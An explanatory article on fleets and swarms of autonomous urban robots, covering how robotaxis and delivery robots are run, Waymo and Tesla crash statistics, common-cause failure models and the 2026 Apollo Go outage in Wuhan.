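# Fleets and swarms of autonomous robots in cities: how they fail, who supervises them and how their safety is shown

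## What machine fleets work in cities, and how are they run?

Autonomous robots now carry passengers, deliver meals and parcels, and sweep streets in many cities, with no driver on board. Most belong to a *fleet*, a group of many machines that one operator runs, usually with shared software, a central dispatcher and staff who help remotely. In a *swarm*, many machines coordinate through local rules and information, without a central controller. Both can fail in ways that a single machine cannot. For example, a bad software update can reach every car on the same night, or a stopped delivery robot can block the one behind it. The likelihood of such failures depends a good deal on which parts the machines share.

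### The machines

A robotaxi is a passenger car, usually electric, with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). It weighs about two tonnes and keeps up with traffic. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

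Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for the 13 metropolitan areas that Waymo served at the start of September, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Dividing these by the service areas in the same list gives roughly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles, one and a half in San Francisco and half a car in Phoenix. These densities are rough because most of the inputs are lower bounds. Density probably matters more than the national total when cars get in each other's way.

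Chinese operators work on a similar scale. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026). WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis a month later, out of about 4,100 driverless vehicles of all kinds, according to its own third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October, according to Huxiu's comparison of the three companies, *小马智行* (2026).

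Sidewalk delivery robots are much smaller. Jacobs, in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, calls them "cooler-sized". They weigh a small fraction of what a car does and travel on the pavement at close to walking pace. Serve Robotics, which came out of Uber, has about 2,000 of them, including more than 500 in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). By August it had reached its eighth large American market, according to its announcement *Serve Launches Robot Delivery with Wonder* (2026). Jacobs puts two rivals, Starship Technologies and Coco, in the low thousands as well. That may have been early for Coco, since Coco Robotics (2026) said in February that it was on track to reach thousands of robots by the end of the year. Coco's newest model also uses bike lanes and roads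 where cities permit it.

Driverless parcel vans, which are between a cooler and a car in size, are so far mostly Chinese. Xinhua's *Unmanned wheels roll out farther and faster delivery network in China* describes vans that travel at 40 km/h and carry up to 800 kg. Chinese companies had deployed more than 6,000 such vehicles by mid-2025.

Published figures on street cleaning cover individual projects. Twelve driverless sweepers started work on the main roads of one district of Shenyang in March 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *自動運転の大型清掃車隊が瀋陽に導入* (2026). They run for eight hours at a stretch and return by themselves to take on water, charge and dump their load. In Nanjing, some sweepers clean up to 7,000 square metres an hour, according to Xinhua's *Robot cleans 7,000 m² in an hour* (2026). If such a machine sweeps a strip two metres wide, it moves at 3.5 km/h, a slow walking pace.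 The 72 robots of various kinds counted last summer in Global Times' *72 robot ‘employees’ deployed across 14 Beijing parks* (2026) include smaller cleaning robots.

These counts are incomplete, and China must have well more than the dozens of sweepers they cover. Some of WeRide's roughly 1,800 vehicles other than robotaxis are presumably sweepers, since the company runs sweepers in Singapore and elsewhere. Large suppliers are also entering the market. Huawei's cloud business and the equipment maker Fulongma opened presales of a self-driving sanitation vehicle in November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Huawei Starts Presales of First Self-Driving Sanitation Vehicles With Fulongma*.

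### One ride through a fleet

Suppose someone orders a robotaxi from a restaurant to a railway station. The request passes through much the same parts of the system at every company, though the details differ.

The phone app sends both addresses to the operator's cloud service, which runs in a distant data centre. Dispatch software there checks the trip against the *operational design domain*, the places and conditions the car was designed for. If the domain excludes standing water and the underpass by the station has flooded, the software should plan a drop-off on the near side or refuse the trip. Otherwise it picks a car based on distance, battery charge and expected demand, and sends it the job over the mobile network.

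From then on the car drives itself. Its onboard computer reads the sensors many times a second, works out what is nearby and how it is likely to move, plans a path, and steers and brakes accordingly. Engineers keep this work on the vehicle so that the car can still brake without a phone signal. Coco's new robot also processes its data on board, without relying on a cloud connection. A machine can therefore keep sensing its surroundings during a network outage, but it loses contact with the dispatcher and anyone who could help.

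The onboard computer also compares the sensor readings with a stored map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Every car in the city loads the same map, so when one car meets a closed street, the operator can mark the closure once and send all the others round it, but a wrong entry also reaches every car.

Suppose a road crew has turned a left-turn lane into a bus lane and nobody has corrected the map. The wrong map entry is a *fault*, an underlying defect, and it may have no effect for weeks. Then the dispatcher sends our car that way, and the car can find no permitted path across the junction. This temporary loss of function is a *failure*. Engineers distinguish the two because a fault may never cause a failure, or it may cause one in every car that takes that turn.

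The stuck car sends its camera pictures and a request for help to an operations centre. A person there looks at the junction and confirms that the car may go straight on and turn at the next street. This is *remote assistance*, advice or confirmation from a distant person to a machine that still drives itself. *Remote driving* is direct control of a machine's steering and speed from a distance, as when somebody uses a joystick to back a delivery robot out of the gap between a parked scooter and a wall. Network delay matters much more in remote driving. If the picture arrives half a second late, a car travelling at 30 km/h has moved about four metres by the time the person steering it sees the picture, whereas the same delay in a piece of advice only delays the passenger by half a second.

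If no answer comes, or the answer does not help, the car should reach its *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state its designers intend when it cannot continue. A robotaxi with a dead front camera might pull in to the kerb, switch on its hazard lights and stay there. If no kerb is free, it may have to stop in the lane.

Operators keep roadside crews who restart a stopped machine, drive it off by hand or tow it. When Serve's robots get stuck or people attack them, a "remote pilot" or a worker in the street, called a "robot wrangler", steps in, according to the Los Angeles Times. The wrangler can take a while to arrive if the stuck robot is blocking the street. Operators want to spread the cost of both jobs over as many machines as possible, so they set staffing levels on the assumption that only a few machines will need help at any one time.

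After the trip, the recordings go back to the operator, engineers use them to improve the driving software, and the new version goes out to the fleet. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, often points out that every delivery makes the whole fleet smarter, but a software update will also spread any mistake it contains to the whole fleet.

Other fleets use simpler versions of this chain. Couriers in Inner Mongolia send off a parcel van with a few taps in an app and can track it as it drives. In Hefei, a cloud platform finds litter in pictures from drones and driverless vehicles and issues work orders automatically, according to Anhui News' promotional piece *Unmanned Sanitation Boosts Efficiency, Hefei Optimizes Urban Governance* (2026). Sometimes several companies share the work. Outside China, WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the vehicles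 and handle the other operations. The person who sees a stalled car on a screen may therefore work for a different firm, in a different country, from the crew that has to move it.

### DustBot, an early trial

Central control of street robots is older than the robotaxi business. From 15 June to 7 August 2010, a robot named DustCart collected household rubbish in Peccioli, a small medieval town in Tuscany. The European Union had funded its development through the DustBot project. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011) describe the trial as one of the first anywhere in which a robot performed a public service in the street rather than demonstrating one. They count 35 users. The EU's page on the project, CORDIS's *DustCart*, lists around 100 households, which may be the number in the area rather than the number that took part.

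*Europe shows its first mobile robotic bin-on-call* (Vision Systems Design, 2010) describes a robotic bin, about the size of a person, that came to the door when a resident telephoned. It had three levels of control. The robot avoided obstacles by itself. A wireless network in the streets located it, calculated its route and sent it commands. At the top level, people in a control centre watched the camera pictures and stepped in only if the technology failed or an emergency arose.

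DustBot, whose full title includes the words "networked and cooperating robots", had only two machines under one system. It had no accidents, but congestion was one of its main problems because the streets of Peccioli were too narrow for robots and cars together.

### Waste collection without a dispatcher

*Urban Swarms* (Alfeo, Castelló Ferrer and colleagues, 2018) describes how a swarm might do the same job. The robots receive no orders. They coordinate as ants do, by leaving marks that others find later, a method biologists call stigmergy. The marks are numbers in RFID tags, cheap radio chips that a passing robot can read and rewrite. A tag at every road crossing stores a trail strength for each road that leaves the crossing, and the way to the nearest depot.

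A robot starts by wandering. At each crossing it usually takes the road with the strongest trail, but sometimes it picks one at random so that the swarm does not keep returning to the same few bins. When it finds a bin with a full load ready, it collects the load and follows the tags to the nearest depot. On the way it strengthens the trail on the roads that lead back to the bin, adding more if the bin held more waste. When its battery runs low, it goes to a depot for a fresh one.

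For the road by which a robot has just arrived, the update of the tag is:

new trail = old trail − (E × A × t) + (A × W) + (D × M)

A is the amount of trail added per unit of waste, W is the number of units in the bin the robot has just visited, and t is the time since a robot last updated the tag. E sets how fast trails fade. The last term adds a share D of the strongest trail on the previous tag, M, which spreads the signal to neighbouring streets. In an invented example, the old trail is 10, A = 2, E = 0.0015, t = 1,000, D = 0.4 and M = 5. A robot coming from a bin with three units of waste leaves a trail of 10 − 3 + 6 + 2 = 15, while one carrying nothing leaves 10 − 3 + 0 + 2 = 9. Trails to bins with more waste therefore grow and the others fade, although no robot has information about the whole town.

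All of this happened in a computer simulation of the Kendall area of Cambridge, Massachusetts, built on the real street map and positions of 274 public bins. Ten thousand simulated citizens moved between homes, workplaces and shops, and dropped rubbish when they came within 50 metres of a bin that still had room. The amount, 0.82 kg per person per day, came from official waste statistics. Alfeo and colleagues modelled the robots on an existing self-driving tricycle from the MIT Media Lab, which carries up to 120 kg at up to 40 km/h. They varied the number of robots (20, 35 or 50), the load, the number of depots and two settings of the trail rules, and ran every combination ten times.

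The baseline was the city's actual service, a single truck that empties all the bins once a day in about 70 minutes. Uncollected waste averaged 21.2% of the bins' total capacity with the truck and 6.1% with 35 robots and three depots. The share of bins that were full, and so unusable, fell from 20.2% (about 55 bins) to almost none. The paper gives this last figure as both 0.07% and 0.7%, but even 0.7% is only two bins.

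These big differences reveal less about swarms than they seem to, because 35 robots that collect all day ought to beat one truck that comes by once. A comparison with the same 35 tricycles under a central dispatcher would have been more informative, but Alfeo and colleagues did not run one. Such a dispatcher is plausible, since the model of bin that Cambridge uses already has a wireless data link. The study also describes no robot breakdowns, so it does not show how a swarm copes with them.

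One of its minor findings is more directly relevant to groups of machines. Extra depots shortened the robots' trips and cut the amount of uncollected waste, but they did not reduce the number of full bins and may have slightly increased it. Alfeo and colleagues' explanation is that every loaded robot heads for a depot, so trails build up around the depots, and robots caught among them seldom reach the bins beyond. The effect was tiny, but it is a clear example of *emergent behaviour*, which is group behaviour that is not written into any single member's rules.

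### How far evidence carries over

Today's large deployments are fleets, not swarms. Waymo's cars, Serve's robots and the sweepers in Shenyang all depend on their operators' central services and staff. Swarms of robots that collect waste in real streets are still a research idea.

This limits how far evidence about fleets applies to swarms, and vice versa. A cloud outage that strands several hundred taxis is a serious matter for fleet operators, but a swarm has no such service to lose. A fleet operator can also see every vehicle on a screen and order them all to stop, whereas a swarm has no control room and needs some extra device before anyone can do either. Similarly, a laboratory swarm that keeps working after losing a few members provides little reassurance about 1,200 cars that all depend on the same dispatcher.

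Swarms share some problems with fleets. A stopped robot takes up street space whether a dispatcher or a trail sent it there, a problem that arose in Peccioli with only two robots. Swarm robots usually run copies of one program, so a programming error is in all of them, as it is in a fleet. The robots in *Urban Swarms* also share tags, so a corrupted tag at a busy crossing would misdirect every robot that passed until enough of them had overwritten it.

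## How often do these machines hurt people, and what do crash rates leave out?

Only Waymo has driven far enough, and published enough, for a serious comparison with human drivers. On ordinary city streets, its cars get into far fewer injury crashes per mile than people do. Some of the usual objections make the difference smaller, but none eliminates it. It is not yet known whether fewer people die. Tesla's record is short and looks poor, and nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate for sidewalk robots.

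### Waymo's figures

A crash rate is a number of crashes divided by a distance, usually a million miles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report the crashes of automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. It does not require them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and its competitors do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (The IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.)

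The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, who analysed 56.7 million miles in 2025. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The company has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, the distance its cars covered without a driver in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

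| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

We can calculate the intervals from the number of crashes if we treat the human rate as exactly known. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 95%, which implies 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes would be plausible for a fleet that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The count may still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it has the police report.

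The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touches a moving or waiting Waymo, whoever was at fault.

Waymo's improvement over the benchmark varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes makes sense if most of them involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which good software can do only so much to prevent.

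### An outside check

Waymo's employees chose the method behind these figures, which is a fair reason for doubt. In the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the comparison differently. They took the federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant events, and read the remaining 736 accounts. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

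Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by then, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 68% fewer crashes (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, but the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

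The results for smaller categories are much less certain. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag reports that it had driven only about 555,000 miles there, which works out to two crashes. The company has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was also higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and Waymo's later data also show a large reduction.

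The IIHS study is not fully independent either, because it uses Waymo's mileage figures and the operators wrote the crash accounts that Teoh and colleagues read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify similar accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model, which read only the text, agreed in just seven. The operators' wording seems to have influenced the model, and it may influence human readers too.

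Teoh and colleagues consider their own count cautious, partly because police involvement appears in the reports of only 68% of the crashes they classed as definitely reportable. But it also appears in 42% of the reports in the "maybe" group and 16% of those in the much larger group they set aside. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 82 crashes, not 64. The rate would then be 1.6 per million miles, still 60% below the human rate.

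### Is the comparison fair?

A common objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, where such people do drive, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that also compared its cars with newer human-driven ones. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% lower than for recent models, so the age of the other cars explains very little of the difference.

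The choice of area matters more. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's approach seems right in principle, but the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the uncorrected IIHS figure.

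The mix of roads also affects these comparisons. Both leave out freeways, so they don't show how the cars perform there. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. This suggests that the cars spend more time on slow streets than people do, although about a quarter of the human crashes have no recorded speed limit. Waymo's weighting by district should correct for part of this difference. It does not adjust for the time of day, which may make the company's cars look worse in the comparison, because more of their crashes happen in the dark and driving late at night is riskier for everyone.

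NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68 to get its benchmark for human drivers. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but it would have to be very wrong to reverse the result. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

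Finally, many robotaxis have nobody inside to hurt, such as those on their way to a customer, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Jang examined crashes of several companies' driverless vehicles that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes, but the share was 44% when the robotaxi had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

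Waymo has a good reply to this. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. An empty car also has no occupant to injure, which is a real safety benefit as long as empty trips don't add much traffic.

A reduction in injury crashes of well over half seems solid for Waymo's cars on city streets, but the exact figure of 82% seems less certain. These findings don't apply to other companies. Jang's study covers all the operators that report to NHTSA, but it compares types of crashes, not how often they happen.

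### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, two with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* repeats an estimate by the news site Electrek that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one minor crash every 229,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crash about four times as often.

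That comparison is slightly unfair to Tesla, because companies have to report minor crashes that most drivers don't report. Waymo's reports are a better comparison, and Dagens puts Waymo at one crash every 98,000 miles. At that rate, Tesla would have had about eight crashes in the same distance. It had 14, but the 95% interval around that count runs from about 7.7 to 23.5, so chance could just about explain the difference.

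I would not take much comfort from this if I were Tesla.

 

Tesla's record looks worse than its crash count alone suggests, for two reasons. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that in the first months each car carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so Tesla's total leaves out some minor contacts that Waymo's older reports include.

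Outsiders can learn little from individual crashes because Tesla redacts its accounts of them as confidential business information. In December 2025 it changed a report from the previous July, which had listed only property damage, to show an injury with hospital treatment. According to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, the newer Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, but a crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have lately grown faster than its miles.

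### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet may have none for a long time, whether or not it is safer than people. Suppose deaths occur independently at a true rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record, we set this chance at 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The American rate in 2023 was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 1.26 × 100 million, or about 238 million miles, without a death to show that it does no worse. The national rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The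 required distance would be about 270 million miles at the lowest of those rates and 215 million at the highest.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore be just about enough if nobody had died. But at least three people have died in crashes that involved one of its driverless cars:

- In January 2025 a car travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed a man of 27, according to humanoidliability.pages.dev's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*.
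- In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove off, as *Data* reports.
- In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) adds.

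In each case a human driver or rider caused the first impact. But in the best-known death in the field, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit Elaine Herzberg directly in Arizona in 2018.

Fault does not matter for this calculation, because the human rate also includes people whom somebody else hit. With one or more deaths the rule of three no longer applies, but the same reasoning gives a longer distance:

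| Deaths so far | Highest expected number that fits (95%) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 377 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 500 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 615 million |

The first two deaths occurred within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. They give a rate of 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, lower than the national rate, but the upper bound of the estimate is 2.3. Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths and says it has not driven far enough to detect one.

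The national rate is not an ideal benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. Waymo's upper bound of 2.3 is slightly above that, so its fatal crash rate can't yet be shown to be lower. That may change fairly soon, since its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco alone added more than 50 million miles in the first half of 2026.

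However, the calculation treats all miles as alike, even though Waymo regularly changes its software and pools the miles of every version. If an update made the cars less safe, the past crash record could understate their current risk.

### Sidewalk robots

Delivery robots are much less likely than cars to kill anyone. A 50 kg robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has more than 190,000. The robots can still knock people over, trip them or get in their way, and a robot in the way can be dangerous for somebody who cannot step around it.

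In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described how a Starship robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road when the traffic lights were about to change. The university paused the robot trial. In 2024 an employee of Arizona State University reported an injury after another Starship robot ran into her on campus. These individual accounts don't show how common such events are.

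Calculating a crash rate for delivery robots requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, and the public has neither. The Standing General Order applies to motor vehicles on public roads, not to delivery robots on the pavement. When a Waymo and a Serve robot collided in Los Angeles in December 2024, the order applied to Waymo but placed no reporting duty on Serve. If a company pays for damage to a parked car or a shop front, there may be no public record of it. Some cities set their own conditions, but these do not create a national record. The companies do not publish comparable mileage figures, and there is no good benchmark for the human couriers the robots replace.

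Mileage might not be the right measure, because a robot that blocks a kerb ramp for ten minutes covers no distance in that time. Hours on the pavement, or encounters with wheelchair users, would be a better basis for measuring obstruction. Recording how long each robot stood still and how much of the pavement's width it left free would also help, and the operators' systems could probably do this already.

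### Harm without a collision

Robotaxis have a similar gap in their records. Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, but not the delay to everyone behind the car or the passenger who has to get out and walk. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) notes that blocked junctions and delayed ambulances rarely appear in the federal data. Crash rates also leave out incidents like one in Dallas, where a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

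Crash rates also leave out near misses. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the injury rate doesn't include the event. Eleven days later another Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph. The child had minor injuries, so that crash is counted, although the car may well have driven better than the one in Austin.

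An average per mile also doesn't show whether events happen close together. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a year and has 365 *stoppages*, in which a car stands still where it should be moving, its rate is 7.3 per million miles whether one car stops each day or 365 cars stop on the same evening. A single tow truck could handle one stopped car a day, but not 365 in an evening.

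## How can one fault affect a hundred machines at once?

If 365 cars stop on the same evening, they almost certainly stopped for the same reason. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several machines fail at about the same time. Human drivers rarely fail this way, because one driver misreading a sign does not make others misread it. But the cars in a fleet run the same program, load the same map and depend on the same servers, so they can all fail together.

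### What the machines share

A mistake in a software or map update can reach the whole fleet within days, and a mistake on the operator's servers can reach it within seconds. The cars also need a working connection to those servers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, had at least four outages from May 2022 on in which cars lost contact with its servers, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*. The outage of 28 June affected nearly 60 cars. During these outages, cars were stuck for long periods with no driver to take over. A mobile network failure could affect the cars of every company that uses the network.

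Sometimes the machines have no defect and the shared cause is in their surroundings. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos, some for so long that their batteries ran flat (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). The city's power cut of December 2025 was the same kind of cause on a larger scale. Many Waymos stopped at dead traffic lights, and Fortune (2025) described some standing in the middle of junctions.

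### The beta factor

Reliability engineers quantify this problem with the *beta-factor model*, which they first used for backup equipment in nuclear plants. A second emergency pump adds little safety if the same cause disables both pumps. In the model, a fraction β (beta) of each machine's failures comes from causes that disable every machine at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect only that machine.

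Suppose a fleet has N vehicles and each has a small chance p of stopping in a given hour. Then:

chance that the whole fleet stops in an hour = β × p

expected number of vehicles stopped in an hour = N × (1 − β) × p + N × β × p = N × p

β cancels out of the second line. For 1,000 vehicles with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, the expected number is 0.1 an hour, or one stopped car every ten hours, whatever β is. But β makes a great difference to how the stoppages are spread over time. This is what the fleet should expect in 100,000 hours, which is 11.4 years of operation round the clock:

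| β | Vehicles that stop alone | Stops of the whole fleet | Average time between whole-fleet stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | practically never |
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.1 | 114 years |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1 | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 2.3 years |

With β at zero, the chance that all 1,000 cars stop in the same hour is 1 in 10^4000. Even five stopping in one hour would happen about once in 1,500 years. With β at 10%, the total is still 10,000 stoppages, but 1,000 of them happen in a single hour.

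The first formula does not include the size of the fleet. If the operator doubles the number of cars, whole-fleet stops happen no more often, but each one strands twice as many cars. Evidence about these stops therefore accumulates with the hours the whole fleet has been running, or fleet-hours, and not with vehicle miles. In late 2025 Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). With twice as many cars, Waymo would have accumulated 4 million miles a week, but still only 168 fleet-hours.

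By the rule of three, an operator would need about 34 years without a fleet-wide stop to show with 95% confidence that its fleet stops less than once in 11.4 years. No robotaxi service is close to that old. Ten separate fleets could collect the same number of hours in under three and a half years, but only if they shared nothing important, and the result would describe the average fleet rather than any particular one.

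The model is crude because it assumes a failure affects either one machine or all of them. In practice, a common cause often affects only part of a fleet, as one did in Wuhan.

### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, traffic police in Wuhan, in central China, began receiving calls about driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, and the police sent officers to work with its staff (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Some cars had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

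Sources differ on how many of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. TechNode reported dozens. A traffic officer in a video said 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, while ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a review written a hundred days later, gives about 80 to 100. The size of the fleet is even less certain, with estimates ranging from about 400 cars in Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, to more than 1,000 in Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Between a twelfth and a quarter of the fleet therefore seems to have stopped. Some of the other cars may have been parked or charging, and nobody has explained what happened to the rest.

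The doors opened, but many passengers did not dare to get out. Wuhan's ring roads are elevated and have no traffic lights, and traffic was passing on both sides of some cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026) carries the account of a Mr Lu, who sat between lanes of fast-moving lorries. He could not reach anyone with the SOS button, and his calls through the rear screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours his car drove itself to the hard shoulder. He stayed inside until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived some time after eleven.

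Other passengers did get through. One who pressed the emergency button got an answer in about ten seconds, was told of a network fault and walked away from the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger told journalists he had needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. These accounts suggest an overloaded call centre more than a dead line, although both may have contributed. Either way, the arrangements for helping stranded passengers failed in the same hour as the cars, which is how a common cause can disable both a system and its backup.

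The police reported no injuries. Their first statement did not mention collisions, but several outlets reported them. ifeng's review describes several rear-end crashes in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars, and Carscoops describes dashcam footage of one. So the outage probably caused crashes, but their number is unknown.

The only official explanation so far is "system failure", a preliminary finding that the police announced within hours. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was looking for the root cause and would publish its conclusions. As of early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its remedy, according to FintecDaily.

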